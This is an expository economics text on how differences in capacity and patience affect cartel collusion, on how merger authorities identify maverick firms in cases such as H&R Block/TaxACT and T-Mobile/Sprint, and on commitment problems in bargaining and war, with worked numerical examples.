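In *Tacit collusion, firm asymmetries and numbers*, Davies, Olczak and Coles (2011) found that the Commission, when judging mergers, rarely expects tacit collusion (coordination without an explicit agreement) except in markets with two roughly equal firms. Explicit cartels often have more members and greater inequality between them. Direct communication may help unequal firms agree, but comparing predicted collusion with detected cartels cannot establish that.

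### An experiment with unequal capacities

Fonseca and Normann (2008), in *Mergers, Asymmetries and Collusion*, tested the theory with 60 participants at Royal Holloway College, University of London. Each participant set prices for one firm in a market with 300 simulated buyers who would pay up to 100 for a unit. Total capacity was always 402, but the number of firms and their capacities differed across four treatments, each with six markets. The same participants stayed together for at least 30 periods, after which each further period had a five-in-six chance of taking place.

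| Capacities | Critical discount factor | Predicted competitive price | Average price observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134, 134, 134 | 0.33 | 32 | 65 |
| 160, 134, 108 | 0.40 | 48 | 44 |
| 201, 201 | 0.50 | 66 | 78 |
| 268, 134 | 0.67 | 83 | 73 |

Among markets with the same number of firms, prices were about 12 lower when capacities were unequal, as the theory of collusion predicts. But prices were about 20 higher in two-firm markets than in three-firm markets, even though two-firm markets also have higher thresholds. The theory of ordinary competition correctly predicts the second result but not the first. A merger that turned three equal firms into two with capacities of 268 and 134 would combine both effects and raise prices by about 7, but this increase was not statistically significant.

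Impatience cannot explain why inequality lowered prices, because the five-in-six chance of continuing corresponds to a discount factor of 0.83, above every threshold in the table. The kind of disagreement over terms that probably hampered the players in Mason's experiment cannot explain it either, because every firm here did best at a common price of 100, and at equal prices buyers split among the firms in proportion to capacity.

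In the unequal markets, average prices were below the competitive prediction, so a failure to collude cannot fully explain the low prices. More than a third of the prices in the unequal three-firm markets were lower than any price a rational competitor would charge. In the equal markets, all the firms charged the same price in only 12 of 480 cases, and never in two consecutive periods, so the higher prices there may not have come from collusion.

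## Can patient and impatient members share a market?

The capacity models in the previous section give every firm the same discount factor. Real firms discount the future differently, partly because their cost of capital differs. A firm that borrows at 10 per cent a year has an annual discount factor of 0.91, while one that borrows at 25 per cent has a factor of 0.8. Small firms with limited access to credit may face the higher rate.

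Managers also differ in patience. Obara and Zincenko (2017), in *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms*, review research that found managers favour the short term when their pay depends on the current share price, or when they could lose their jobs over a low one. Parilina and Tampieri (2022), in *Faking Patience with Tacit Collusion*, add that a manager close to retirement may care little about later profits, while a new manager may care more. A company could likewise give its language-model pricing agent a shorter horizon than its rivals have.

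### The share each member needs

In the benchmark market from the first section, n firms with equal costs charge the monopoly price and together earn Π per period. Any one of them could take all of Π once by undercutting the others. As shown there, member i, with discount factor δᵢ, keeps the agreement only if its market share is at least 1 − δᵢ.

The shares must add up to one, so the agreement can hold only if the minimum shares add up to one or less:

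(1 − δ₁) + (1 − δ₂) + … + (1 − δₙ) ≤ 1.

The left-hand side is n minus the sum of the discount factors, so the average discount factor must be at least (n − 1)/n. This is the same threshold that each firm must meet when all are identical.

Three firms with discount factors of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 need market shares of at least 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5 to keep cooperating, which add up to exactly 1. If the third firm's discount factor falls to 0.4, it needs a share of 0.6. The minimum shares then add up to 1.1, so no division of the market can keep all three firms cooperating. A lower cartel price doesn't help, because it reduces the gain from cheating and the profit from cooperating in the same proportion.

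Harrington (1989), in *Collusion among asymmetric firms*, established this threshold for stationary agreements, in which the price and shares never change. Obara and Zincenko proved that it also applies to all other agreements. If the average is below (n − 1)/n, firms compete the price down to cost in every period of any equilibrium.

The three firms with factors of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 cannot hold the monopoly price by letting the least patient one sell more now and less later. At that price, each firm must always expect profits worth at least Π, or it will undercut. The three firms together must therefore expect at least 3Π, of which this period's sales provide only Π. The other 2Π must come from later profits, but if each firm expects just Π from next period on, those profits are worth only 1.9Π in total today. The members must therefore promise at least one firm more than Π from next period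 on, and the total excess must then grow by at least 11 per cent every period until the market's profits cannot cover it.

### Flexible and fixed shares

Differences in patience do not in themselves make collusion harder when market shares are flexible, because only the average discount factor matters. Firms with factors of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 can collude as easily as firms with 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. A member whose factor is 0.1 lower needs another 10 per cent of the market, which a member whose factor is 0.1 higher can give up. Even firms with factors of 0.95 and 0.05 could share a market if the patient one accepted 5 per cent of it.

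With equal shares, the least patient member determines whether the agreement holds. Each of three firms then needs a discount factor of at least 0.67, so the group with factors of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 fails even though its average is high enough. The most patient firm gets a third of the market when a tenth would be enough to keep it in the agreement. An agreement that bases shares on past sales also fails unless those shares happen to give every member the minimum it needs.

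Obara and Zincenko assume that firms charging the same price can communicate to divide the buyers however they like. This assumption is more realistic for an explicit cartel than for firms that never talk.

Unequal capacity can make collusion easier when members differ in patience. In the previous section's model, if each firm's rivals can together serve the whole market, a firm with capacity k and discount factor δ needs at least k(1 − δ) customers to keep colluding. Suppose three firms with discount factors of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 can each serve 80 of the market's 100 customers. They need 16, 40 and 48 customers, or 104 in total, which is four too many. Moving 20 units of capacity from the least patient firm to the most patient would change these requirements to 20, 40 and 36, or 96 in total, which the market can supply.

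### Paying the impatient first

When two cartel members discount future profits differently, both can do better than they would with constant market shares if the impatient firm sells more at first and the patient firm sells more later. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.6 per period, a dollar of profit ten periods from now is worth 35 cents today to the patient firm and less than one cent to the impatient one.

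If one period of monopoly profit counts as 1, an equal split is worth 5 to the patient firm and 1.25 to the impatient one. If the impatient firm instead served the whole market for two periods and then left it to the patient firm, the patient firm would get 8.1 and the impatient firm 1.6. But in the third period the impatient firm would have no future profit from the agreement to lose, so it would undercut.

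To prevent that, the impatient firm must always keep at least 40 per cent of the market. If it serves the whole market for one period and 40 per cent from then on, the payoffs are 5.4 for the patient firm and 1.6 for the impatient one. Both still do better than under an equal split, but the patient firm loses most of the gain it would have made under the first plan.

In *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*, Lehrer and Pauzner (1999) proved that trading payoffs across time widens the range of possible outcomes in two-player games, but that many such trades cannot be sustained however patient the players are. The price-setting market is a favourable case, because the share that an impatient firm must keep shrinks towards zero as the firm becomes more patient. In *Repeated Games Without Public Randomization*, Dasgupta and Ghosh (2019) extended the analysis to larger groups and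 constructed strategies that support the sustainable trades.

In the long run, efficient agreements divide the market into fixed shares. Each member except the most patient gets its minimum share, and the most patient gets the rest. With discount factors of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.7, the final shares are 50, 20 and 30 per cent. This is why Obara and Zincenko conclude that the most patient and the most impatient firms tend to dominate the market.

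Agranov, Kim and Yariv (2023) tested whether people would make such trades in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*. They recruited 204 participants at Princeton for a repeated two-player game. If a pair coordinated, one player earned 6 points and the other 1; otherwise both earned nothing. The players could chat before each game. After every round, each player had a known chance of staying in the game, which served as a discount factor.

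When one player had a 90 per cent chance of continuing and the other 30 per cent, 93 per cent of the later games followed the predicted pattern. The impatient player usually took the 6 points for two or three rounds, and the patient player took them from then on. Even a small difference helped players agree. When both had a 30 per cent chance, 10 per cent of the conversations ended without agreement, compared with fewer than 1 per cent when one player's chance was 40 per cent instead.

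These results are relevant to how unequal members agree on terms, but not to whether they resist cheating, because a player in this game who breaks the plan alone earns nothing that round, whereas a cartel member who undercuts the others can take the whole market.

### A patient leader

Impatient members are paid first in the trades above, but a powerful patient member may prefer to pay them last. *Leader-Driven Collusion* (Ortner, 2026) models a market with one leader and several smaller firms that are no more patient than the leader, and finds the leader's best agreement.

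Suppose the leader has a discount factor of 0.9 and two smaller firms have factors of 0.8. If the price were always at the monopoly level, each small firm would need 20 per cent of the market, leaving the leader 60 per cent. The leader can do better by serving the whole market for two periods, at 64 and then 80 per cent of the monopoly price. From the third period, the price is at the monopoly level and each small firm receives its 20 per cent share.

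The small firms wait because low early prices leave them little to gain by undercutting, and they would lose their future shares if they cheated. Delaying a share from the first period to the third makes it deter cheating in all three periods instead of only the first. Compared with a constant price, the plan raises the leader's payoff from 6 to 6.22 periods of monopoly profit and cuts each small firm's from 1 to 0.64.

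If the agreement gives more weight to the small firms' profits than to the leader's, the order can reverse, so that the small firms serve the whole market first, at the monopoly price, and the leader enters later. Liu (2024), in *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, likewise finds a path on which impatient firms start with the largest share and gradually cede it to patient ones.

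Prices rose gradually at the start of the lysine and citric acid cartels and several vitamin cartels. According to Ortner, the largest firms had proposed collusion to their competitors in all of these cases. In the cartels for beta carotene, vitamin B2 and biotin, the large firms promised smaller members growing market shares. U.S. Steel's share of its market fell from around 50 to 41 per cent, which helped the company defeat a monopoly case in 1920 because it looked like evidence of competition. Under the model, the decline could also be consistent with collusion, since a leader might give up share to keep smaller firms in a cartel.

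The fit is suggestive, but it does not show that differences in patience caused these cartels' behavior. With three or more firms, the model predicts rising prices even if all are equally patient. Harrington's work in 2004 and 2005 explains the gradual rise differently, as a new cartel's way to avoid attracting an antitrust authority's attention. The model's leader also begins by serving the whole market, which no real leader did. Ortner addresses this with a version that limits capacity, so the leader at first sells all it can produce and the smaller firms sell the rest.

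### Is the larger share a reward for weakness?

Impatience raises the share a firm needs, but it also makes the firm keener to settle quickly. Harrington used the Nash bargaining solution, under which two firms with discount factors above 0.5 split the market equally even if one is more patient than the other. This is because a firm's discount factor multiplies the value of every possible share by the same amount in a stationary agreement.

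Andersson (2006), in *Bargaining in Collusive Markets*, found this symmetry surprising and modelled the negotiation as alternating offers. Each rejection delays the cartel by one period, which hurts the impatient firm more. The table applies Andersson's formulas to a firm with a factor of 0.9 that makes the first offer.

| Rival's discount factor | Share the rival needs | Share the rival gets | Value to the rival, in periods of monopoly profit |
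|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 47% | 4.7 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 29% | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 40% | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 60% | 1.0 |

A little impatience reduces the rival's market share because it bargains less well. Below a discount factor of about 0.76, the rival gets the minimum share that keeps it from undercutting, and this share grows as it becomes more impatient. But the rival never gains from impatience by its own valuation, because its minimum share is always worth exactly one period of monopoly profit, which it could get by undercutting.

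Patient owners could profit from appointing an impatient manager, provided the other firm still agreed to collude. With a discount factor of 0.9, they would value a 60 per cent share at 6 periods of monopoly profit, compared with 4.7 for the share that a manager as patient as they are would win.

### When patience is private information

For the same reason, a patient firm may want to appear impatient. In the group with factors of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, the second firm might claim a factor of 0.5 to get half the market. The stated minimum shares would then add up to 110 per cent, and the others might give up on an agreement that could have worked.

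Firms that cannot talk have to infer a rival's patience from what it does. Harrington and Zhao (2012), in *Signaling and tacit collusion in an infinitely repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, study two players who may each be patient or entirely short-sighted. A patient firm can reveal itself by raising its price, but it loses sales if the other does not follow. They cite evidence that a petrol station in Quebec could lose 35 to 50 per cent of a day's sales by charging slightly more than its rivals for a few hours. Each firm therefore has a reason to wait for the other to raise its price first.

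Waiting makes each firm more pessimistic about whether its rival is patient. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is patient, and that a patient rival would raise its price with probability 0.3 in any period. If a period passes without the rival raising its price, the estimate falls to 41 per cent. In the equilibria that Harrington and Zhao examine, the chance of cooperation starting keeps falling. It never reaches zero, but two patient firms may still never start to cooperate.

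Confidence in a rival's patience can also prevent collusion. Parilina and Tampieri add a moderately patient type of firm that cooperates in ordinary periods but cheats when the gain is unusually large, as it might be in a boom. Such a firm benefits from imitating a patient one until a boom arrives, and it benefits more when its rival is more convinced that it is patient. A patient firm that anticipates this will delay full collusion or limit it to ordinary periods.

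## Why do merger authorities look for maverick firms?

A merger can raise prices in two ways. The merged firm may charge more because it no longer competes with the company it bought, or the remaining firms may find it easier to keep prices high together, usually through tacit collusion. Merger authorities call the second danger a coordinated effect. They look for mavericks, firms whose incentives make them unusually likely to disrupt coordination, because a merger may remove the one firm that was holding prices down.

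Authorities have traditionally judged this danger by market concentration. The usual measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares, so a merger raises it by twice the product of the merging firms' shares. By 2002 American courts were giving such figures less weight, partly because their economic basis seemed unsettled. Baker (2002), in *Mavericks, Mergers, and Exclusion*, proposed centering the analysis on the firm that limits how far coordination can go.

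Suppose three firms have 45, 45 and 10 per cent of a market. One large firm would go along with prices up to $10 and the other with prices up to $9.50. The small firm earns more by undercutting once the price exceeds $7, so $7 is the highest price all three can sustain. A merger of the two large firms would raise the concentration index by 4,050 points but leave the highest sustainable price at $7, provided the small firm's incentives stayed the same. If a large firm bought the small one, the index would rise by only 900 points, but the highest sustainable price could rise to $9.50.

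This argument applies where firms can coordinate to different degrees. In the benchmark market of the first section, lowering the agreed price does not make collusion easier, so the firm most tempted to cheat determines whether the firms can collude at all but not how high the price can go.

Baker still considered concentration useful when an authority cannot identify the maverick or predict how a merger would change the maverick's incentives. If every firm is equally likely to be the maverick, a merger between two firms has a one in two chance of involving it in a market of four firms, and a one in five chance in a market of ten. In *Oligopoly Coordination, Economic Analysis, and the Prophylactic Role of Horizontal Merger Enforcement*, Baker and Farrell (2020) later defended a general presumption against mergers that significantly increase concentration in an already concentrated market.

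### The guidelines

The idea of a maverick firm was part of American merger policy before Baker wrote about it. In their 1992 guidelines, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described mavericks as firms with a "greater economic incentive to deviate from the terms of coordination" than most of their rivals. In a repeated game, the maverick is the cartel member with the highest critical discount factor.

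The agencies' 2010 revision put more weight on behaviour. It defined a maverick as a firm whose "disruptive role in the market" benefits customers, and its examples included firms that had resisted industry norms. Owings (2013) argued in *Identifying a Maverick* that neither this definition nor any other legal authority's was persuasive.

In the 2023 guidelines, the agencies listed the elimination of a maverick as one of three primary signs that a merger increases the risk of coordination. The other two are a highly concentrated market and earlier attempts to coordinate, and any one can be enough. The agencies added that a maverick reduces the risk only while it keeps the incentives that make it disruptive.

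The 2023 guidelines remain in force in late 2026. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, confirmed in February 2025 that the commission would keep using them, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) says they still shape merger review. But they do not bind judges. Cornerstone Research's *Are we there yet* (2025) reports that courts have been sceptical of claims of coordinated effects without evidence that the firms coordinated before the merger. This standard suits maverick cases poorly, because a successful maverick prevents the coordination that courts look for.

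The European Commission's 2004 guidelines cover firms with a history of disrupting coordination, for example by "failing to follow price increases by its competitors", and firms whose characteristics give them reason to prefer a different strategy from their rivals. The Commission adopted new guidelines on 7 December 2026, but these apply only to mergers notified from 1 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026). The 2004 text still governs mergers notified earlier.

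Few European merger decisions have depended on the concept. In *The Role of the Maverick Firm Concept in European Commission Merger Decisions*, Bromfield and Olczak (2018) examined 274 decisions from 2000 to 2013 on mergers that raised competition concerns. The Commission considered whether a firm was a maverick in 22 of them and concluded that it was in only five. Even in those five, the Commission mostly used the finding to predict what the merged firm would do on its own.

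### H&R Block and TaxACT

In 2011 the Department of Justice sued to stop the tax preparer H&R Block from buying TaxACT, which made software for people who file their own returns. Intuit, the maker of TurboTax, accounted for 62 per cent of returns prepared with such software, H&R Block for 16 per cent and TaxACT for 13 per cent, according to Economists Incorporated's *Market Definition Key To Decision Blocking H&R Block-TaxACT Merger*. On these figures, the merger would have raised the concentration index by about 416 points and left two companies with roughly nine tenths of the market.

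The evidence that TaxACT was a maverick came mainly from its pricing. In 2005 it offered free federal filing to every taxpayer through a programme run with the tax authority. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia recounted in *United States of America v. H&R Block, Inc. et al* (2011) that Intuit proposed that the companies limit their free offers, and that TaxACT opposed the idea. Intuit, H&R Block and others then persuaded the tax authority to impose limits. TaxACT responded by making the free offer on its own website, and its larger rivals later introduced free products too. In its complaint, the Department of Justice also quoted H&R Block as saying that TaxACT's boxed software put its sales at the retailer Staples "at risk".

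The merging companies denied that TaxACT was a maverick. They argued that together they would compete more effectively against Intuit, and they promised to keep TaxACT's prices unchanged for three years.

Judge Beryl Howell blocked the merger. She focused on whether TaxACT consistently played a role that constrained prices, and found that it did. She considered the argument over the label "maverick" unhelpful, and dismissed a press release in which TaxACT had called itself one as part of "a game of semantic gotcha". She did not doubt that the companies would honour their three-year promise, but held that it could not outweigh the likely harm to competition. Her decision also rested on market concentration, which allowed her to presume coordinated effects unless the companies could show otherwise.

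### T-Mobile and Sprint

T-Mobile's $26 billion purchase of Sprint reduced the number of national mobile networks in the United States from four to three. In 2011 the Department of Justice had opposed AT&T's attempt to buy T-Mobile, partly because it considered T-Mobile a maverick. For the Sprint deal, the department accepted a settlement that transferred Sprint's prepaid brand, Boost Mobile, and other assets to DISH, a satellite television company that planned to build a fourth network. A group of state attorneys general sued to stop the merger.

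Both merging firms had a record of disruption. T-Mobile called itself the "Un-carrier" and introduced changes that its larger rivals had to respond to. Sprint regularly targeted each of its rivals by name and undercut their prices, according to a later consumer lawsuit filed by the law firm Lieff Cabraser (2022). The states argued that three carriers would coordinate more easily than four. T-Mobile and Sprint replied that their combined network would have lower costs and more capacity, which would give them reason to compete harder for customers. They also argued that Sprint was too weak to remain a serious competitor alone.

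In *New York v. Deutsche Telekom AG* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York allowed T-Mobile and Sprint to merge. Judge Victor Marrero agreed that T-Mobile had become a maverick, but he took its record as evidence that it would keep competing aggressively. He also doubted that Sprint could last as a national competitor. According to RCR Wireless News' *Insights from the Sprint/T-Mobile US merger ruling (Part 5)*, the plan for DISH to replace Sprint was a key factor in his decision. The law firm Weil (2020) called his treatment of maverick behaviour unusual, since such a record more often counts against a merger.

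DISH did not become the lasting fourth network that the judge expected. In August 2025 its parent company, EchoStar, agreed to sell spectrum to AT&T for about $23 billion and to serve Boost Mobile's customers mainly through AT&T's network.

The merger's effect on prices is harder to establish. AT&T and Verizon customers represented by Lieff Cabraser allege that it made them pay more. The carriers set most prices nationally, so no American region offers an unaffected comparison, and the merger coincided with the pandemic and the spread of 5G.

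### Can an authority identify a maverick before it acts?

Baker suggested three ways to identify a maverick, summarised in *Endogenous Maverick Behavior* (Kwoka, Batkeyev and Hummel, 2020). An authority can look for the firm that starts price cuts or refuses to follow increases. It can check whether a change at one firm, such as a rise in its costs, moves market prices more than similar changes at other firms do. Or it can look for likely causes of maverick behaviour, such as low costs, spare capacity or impatience.

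Only the third method works without a record of past conduct, and it picks out too many firms. Kwoka and colleagues note that every industry has a lowest-cost firm, but not all have a recognised maverick. Spare capacity is no more reliable a sign. Perrier had far more of it than its rivals before the Nestlé merger, but its list prices still rose in parallel with theirs.

These traits are poor predictors because they determine the market share a firm needs to keep coordinating, while its incentive to cheat also depends on the share it gets. The firms in the previous section's example have discount factors of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. If each gets its minimum share, all three are indifferent between coordinating and cheating, so the least patient firm is no more of a maverick than the others. The two less patient firms would both cheat if the market were split equally. An authority therefore has to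 predict how the firms would divide the market before it can tell which of them would disrupt coordination.

Loertscher and Marx (2021), in *Coordinated Effects in Merger Review*, offer a way to identify mavericks without relying on past conduct. They test whether each firm in a group would gain by joining a scheme to allocate the market. An earlier version of their work defines a maverick as a firm whose presence makes such a scheme unprofitable for the group. Kwoka and colleagues object that the method needs probabilities that are hard to measure and is difficult to adapt to ordinary models of competition.

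Past conduct can also mislead authorities. In the model in *Endogenous cartel formation with heterogeneous firms* (Bos and Harrington, 2010), a small firm that stays outside the cartel looks like a maverick because it always undercuts the members. But it profits from their high price and may do little to restrain it.

The European Commission relies heavily on a firm's conduct when deciding whether it is a maverick. In the five cases where the Commission established a maverick, the firm had an average market share of about 9 per cent, and the evidence was usually about whether that share had been growing. When T-Mobile bought the Austrian operator tele.ring in 2006, the Commission noted that no other company had played such an active role in the market over the previous three years. It approved the merger with remedies that strengthened a smaller rival, Hutchison 3G, which it expected to price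 as aggressively as tele.ring had.

### Does a merger remove a maverick or create one?

When the American agencies revised their 1992 merger guidelines in 1997, they noted that lower costs from a merger might strengthen a maverick's incentive to cut prices, or create a new maverick. The baby-food makers Heinz and Beech-Nut later made this argument for their own merger, though neither had been a maverick before.

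A merger can also weaken a firm's incentive to cut prices. If H&R Block had bought TaxACT, TaxACT's free product would have taken sales from H&R Block's paid ones. T-Mobile gained millions of customers from Sprint, which made any price cut that extended to existing customers more expensive. Extra capacity and lower costs strengthen the incentive to cut prices, so a firm's past aggression is not enough to predict how it will behave after a merger.

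Rivals may want to buy mavericks because mavericks charge lower prices. *Inevitable Monopolies and More Maverick Madness* (2020), a post on Truth on the Market, describes an experiment by Donja Darai, Catherine Roux and Frédéric Schneider in which participants who charged lower prices received more merger offers. The post treats the study as little more than a classroom exercise, and the experiment cannot show how often companies buy rivals for this reason.

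Kwoka and colleagues modelled a maverick whose behaviour changes as it grows. Buyers take 1 − p units at a price of p dollars. A large firm has a unit cost of c, and a small firm has no costs but limited capacity. The small firm can sell everything it makes and leave the large firm to set the price, or the two can maximise joint profit and divide it in proportion to output.

If c is 20 cents and the small firm's capacity is 0.1, it earns 0.055 by acting alone and 0.045 by cooperating. With a capacity of 0.2 it earns 0.1 either way. Beyond that it prefers to cooperate, because its own output now lowers the price too much. The switching point is

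K* = 2c(1 − c) / (1 + 3c).

The capacity at which the small firm starts to prefer cooperation never exceeds about 0.22, however large its cost advantage. If a merger raised its capacity from 0.15 to 0.25, the firm would therefore prefer to cooperate no matter how much its cost advantage grew. If it faced two large firms that competed with each other, it would switch to cooperating at a capacity of only 0.08.

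The result depends on how the firms divide their profit. At a capacity of 0.1, cooperation raises joint profit from 0.1775 to 0.18, so some division would make both firms better off. The small firm refuses only because sharing profit in proportion to output gives its rival part of the gain from the small firm's lower costs. With side payments and a different division, the firms could always gain by cooperating. Kwoka and colleagues acknowledge the profit-sharing rule as a limitation and do not test whether either firm would cheat.

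They cite Southwest Airlines as a maverick that became less aggressive. Its costs per seat mile rose from about 30 per cent below the older airlines' average to 7 per cent below in 2014, and it cut nearly a tenth of its domestic departures between 2007 and 2012. On routes where Southwest had less than a quarter of the market in 2009–2010, its presence lowered the older airlines' fares by 21 per cent. The reduction was greater where its share was between 25 and 75 per cent, but the extra effect disappeared above 75 per cent. These results only partly support the model, because fares were still about a fifth lower on routes Southwest dominated.

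## Why can a rising member not promise to keep today's terms?

When one member of a group is growing stronger, the others can often see that it will soon want better terms. It may sincerely promise to keep the present ones. But if it will later gain by breaking the promise, and no court will enforce it, the others have no reason to rely on it. When a deal that would benefit both sides fails for this reason, political scientists call it a commitment problem.

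Most of the theory comes from research on war. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments fight when fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. Whatever the likely result of a war, both sides would be better off agreeing to a similar division without the losses. Fearon found two main reasons why rational leaders might still fail to agree. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to a deal.

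In Fearon's account of the commitment problem, a declining state may start a war even if it doesn't expect its rival to ever attack. It fights because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept once the rival is stronger.

### What the rising side can offer

Suppose two sides share a flow of benefits worth 1 each period. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, so the whole flow is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 today. Either side can start a fight, and the winner takes the whole flow for ever. The fight lowers each side's payoff by 0.1 in every period from then on.

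If they fought today, the declining side would win with probability 0.7. Fighting now is therefore worth (0.7 − 0.1) × 10 = 6 to the declining side and (0.3 − 0.1) × 10 = 2 to the rising side. A permanent split of 65 to 35 would give them 6.5 and 3.5, so both prefer it to a fight.

Now suppose both sides know that the rising side's chance of winning will jump from 0.3 to 0.8 next period. The rising side can then get (0.8 − 0.1) × 10 = 7 by fighting, twice what the split would give it, so it will reject the split.

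The most the rising member can credibly offer is everything today, which is worth 1, plus what remains of the later flow after it takes its 7. That remainder is 3, or 2.7 at today's value. Waiting is therefore worth at most 3.7 to the declining member, which does better by fighting now for 6.

If the rising side's chance of winning increases only to 0.35, it can secure 2.5 next period. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 7.5 = 7.75 to the other side, and the two can avoid a fight. Waiting and fighting are worth the same to the other side when the rising side's chance reaches about 0.54.

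The limit on what the rising side can transfer today matters as much as its inability to commit to future terms. After a jump to 0.8, its best credible offer is 2.3 short of what the declining side needs. The rising side would be willing to make up the difference, because it would still have 4 instead of the 2 it expects from a fight, but it can hand over only this period's benefits.

### Powell's inefficiency condition

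Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, turned this reasoning into a general condition under which every possible agreement must fail. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem*, later gave a simpler version. Let B be the present value of everything the two sides can share. Let M₁(t) be what the rising side can secure for itself from period t onwards, whatever the other side does, and M₂(t) the same for the declining side. These are their minmax payoffs for the rest of the game. Bargaining breaks down if

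δM₁(t + 1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left-hand side measures how much the rising side's position improves in one period. The right-hand side is the bargaining surplus, or what the two sides gain together by not fighting. An agreement fails if the improvement exceeds the surplus. In the example, the surplus is 10 − (2 + 6) = 2. A jump to 0.8 makes the left-hand side 0.9 × 7 − 2 = 4.3, while a move to 0.35 makes it only 0.25.

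The condition also means that the two sides' claims add up to more than there is to share. With the jump to 0.8, the declining side can secure 6 now and the rising side can secure 7 next period, which is worth 6.3 today, so their claims total 12.3 out of an available 10.

Powell shows that the condition never holds in an ordinary repeated game. Because the game stays the same, neither side's minmax payoff grows, so the left-hand side is at most zero and cannot exceed the surplus, which is at least zero. This is consistent with Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem, which assumes an unchanging game.

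Patience makes an agreement harder to sustain here, although it helps in most cartel models. A patient declining side cares more about the poor terms it will face later and less about receiving everything for one period. With a discount factor of 0.5, the rising side's chance of winning would have to jump above 0.9 to make a fight unavoidable. That threshold falls to 0.5 as the discount factor approaches 1.

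The 3.7 and 7.75 are upper limits because they assume that the rising side will later take only what it could win by fighting. In Fearon's model, the rising side makes all the offers and, once it is strong, leaves the declining side no more than the value of fighting at that point. Under Fearon's assumption, a move to 0.35 makes waiting worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 5.5 = 5.95, slightly less than the 6 from fighting now. The break-even falls from 0.54 to about 0.34.

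If the rising side's chance will end up between those two figures, the outcome depends on who can dictate terms later. The declining side could avoid the fight if it could commit now to rejecting poor terms later, but Fearon points out that it cannot make that commitment either.

### Slow growth can be enough

Colin Krainin argued in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) that slow shifts in power can cause wars if they persist, although Powell's condition, which compares one period with the next, might suggest that only sudden shifts are dangerous.

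Suppose, in the example, that the rising side's chance of winning increases by 0.1 per period for five periods, from 0.3 to 0.8. No single step satisfies Powell's inequality. But the rising side will be able to secure 7 after five periods, which is worth 4.13 today. Even if the rising side hands over everything until then, the declining side can expect at most 10 − 4.13 = 5.87, so it prefers to fight at once.

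More generally, the declining side will not wait if, for any number of periods k,

M₂(t) > B − δᵏM₁(t + k).

Speed still matters when the sides discount the future heavily. If the same rise takes ten periods instead of five, waiting can be worth up to 7.34 to the declining side, and an agreement is possible. But with a discount factor of 0.99, a rise of only one percentage point per period for fifty periods is enough to cause a fight. The whole flow is then worth 100, and the declining side can get 60 by fighting now but at most 57.6 by waiting.

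This result weakens one reason to doubt that the mechanism causes wars. Powell had suggested that differences in economic growth shift military power too slowly to cause a war this way, though he acknowledged how hard it is to choose realistic numbers for such simple models.

He considered the direct evidence strongest in domestic politics, where an election can shift power suddenly. A weak party that happens to win office expects to lose it soon, so it may protect its policies with rigid rules whose drawbacks even its own supporters would otherwise find too great. Rui de Figueiredo found that when American fiscal conservatives were politically weak, they were more likely to propose a line-item veto, which lets a governor strike out individual spending items.

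The historical evidence on war is less clear. German leaders in 1914 feared that Russia's army was growing too strong, and Russia could not credibly promise restraint in the Balkans once its army was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself. They seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

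### Fighting early or rejecting the terms later

The declining side may end an agreement by fighting before strength shifts, as in the example. If it waits, the rising side may end the agreement afterwards by rejecting the old division.

If the declining side has waited and both sides know how strong the other is, they should be able to agree on new terms. After the jump to 0.8, the stronger side can get the equivalent of 0.7 per period by fighting. If the declining side concedes that much, it keeps 0.3 per period, compared with 0.1 if it fights. Powell shows that in standard bargaining models conceding is better than fighting however large the required concession is, because the side that concedes keeps everything the fight would have destroyed.

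The danger is greater if the declining side does not know how strong its rival has become. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the rival would win a fight with probability 0.6, and a 40 per cent chance that the rival would win with probability 0.8. A final offer of 0.7 per period would satisfy the rival in either case and leave the declining side with 0.3. An offer of 0.5 would satisfy only the weaker rival, leaving the declining side with 0.5 if the rival accepts and 0.1 if it fights, an average of 0.34. The lower offer is therefore better for the declining side, even though it carries a 40 per cent risk of a fight.

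Powell doubts that uncertainty explains every fight of this kind. In 1939 Britain became more willing to fight as it learned more about Hitler's aims, because it concluded that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. Some civil wars also last for years after both sides have learned a great deal about each other's strength.

#### Cartels and price wars

In a cartel, the usual equivalent of a fight is a price war, which can end without settling anything. In the first section's example, two firms split 100 buyers equally and each earns $2,000 a month. Suppose both know that the first firm will open its $10 plant next year. If the second firm starts a price war now, it gives up its $2,000 a month and the plant opens anyway. It does better by keeping the agreement for as long as it can.

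Once the plant opens, the first firm can earn almost $5,000 a month under ordinary competition, so it will reject the equal split. A split of 60 buyers to 40 would give it $5,400 and leave the second firm $1,600. Both firms would keep to this agreement if their monthly discount factor were at least 0.9. The plant costs the second firm $400 a month, but the cartel can survive if the firms agree on new shares. Levenstein and Suslow's case studies show a real risk that they will not agree.

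The prospect of failure can also end the cartel early by leading the firms to cheat. In the last month before the plant opens, either firm could undercut the other and earn almost $4,000 instead of $2,000. If both expect no agreement afterwards, neither has anything to lose by doing so. Each then expects the other to cheat that month, so neither has a reason to cooperate the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month back to the present. An agreement on equal shares can last until the plant opens only if the firms expect to agree on new shares afterwards.

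Starting a price war early makes sense for a declining firm only if the war has a lasting effect, such as driving its rival out of business or making it abandon the new plant.

#### Contests that can eliminate a party

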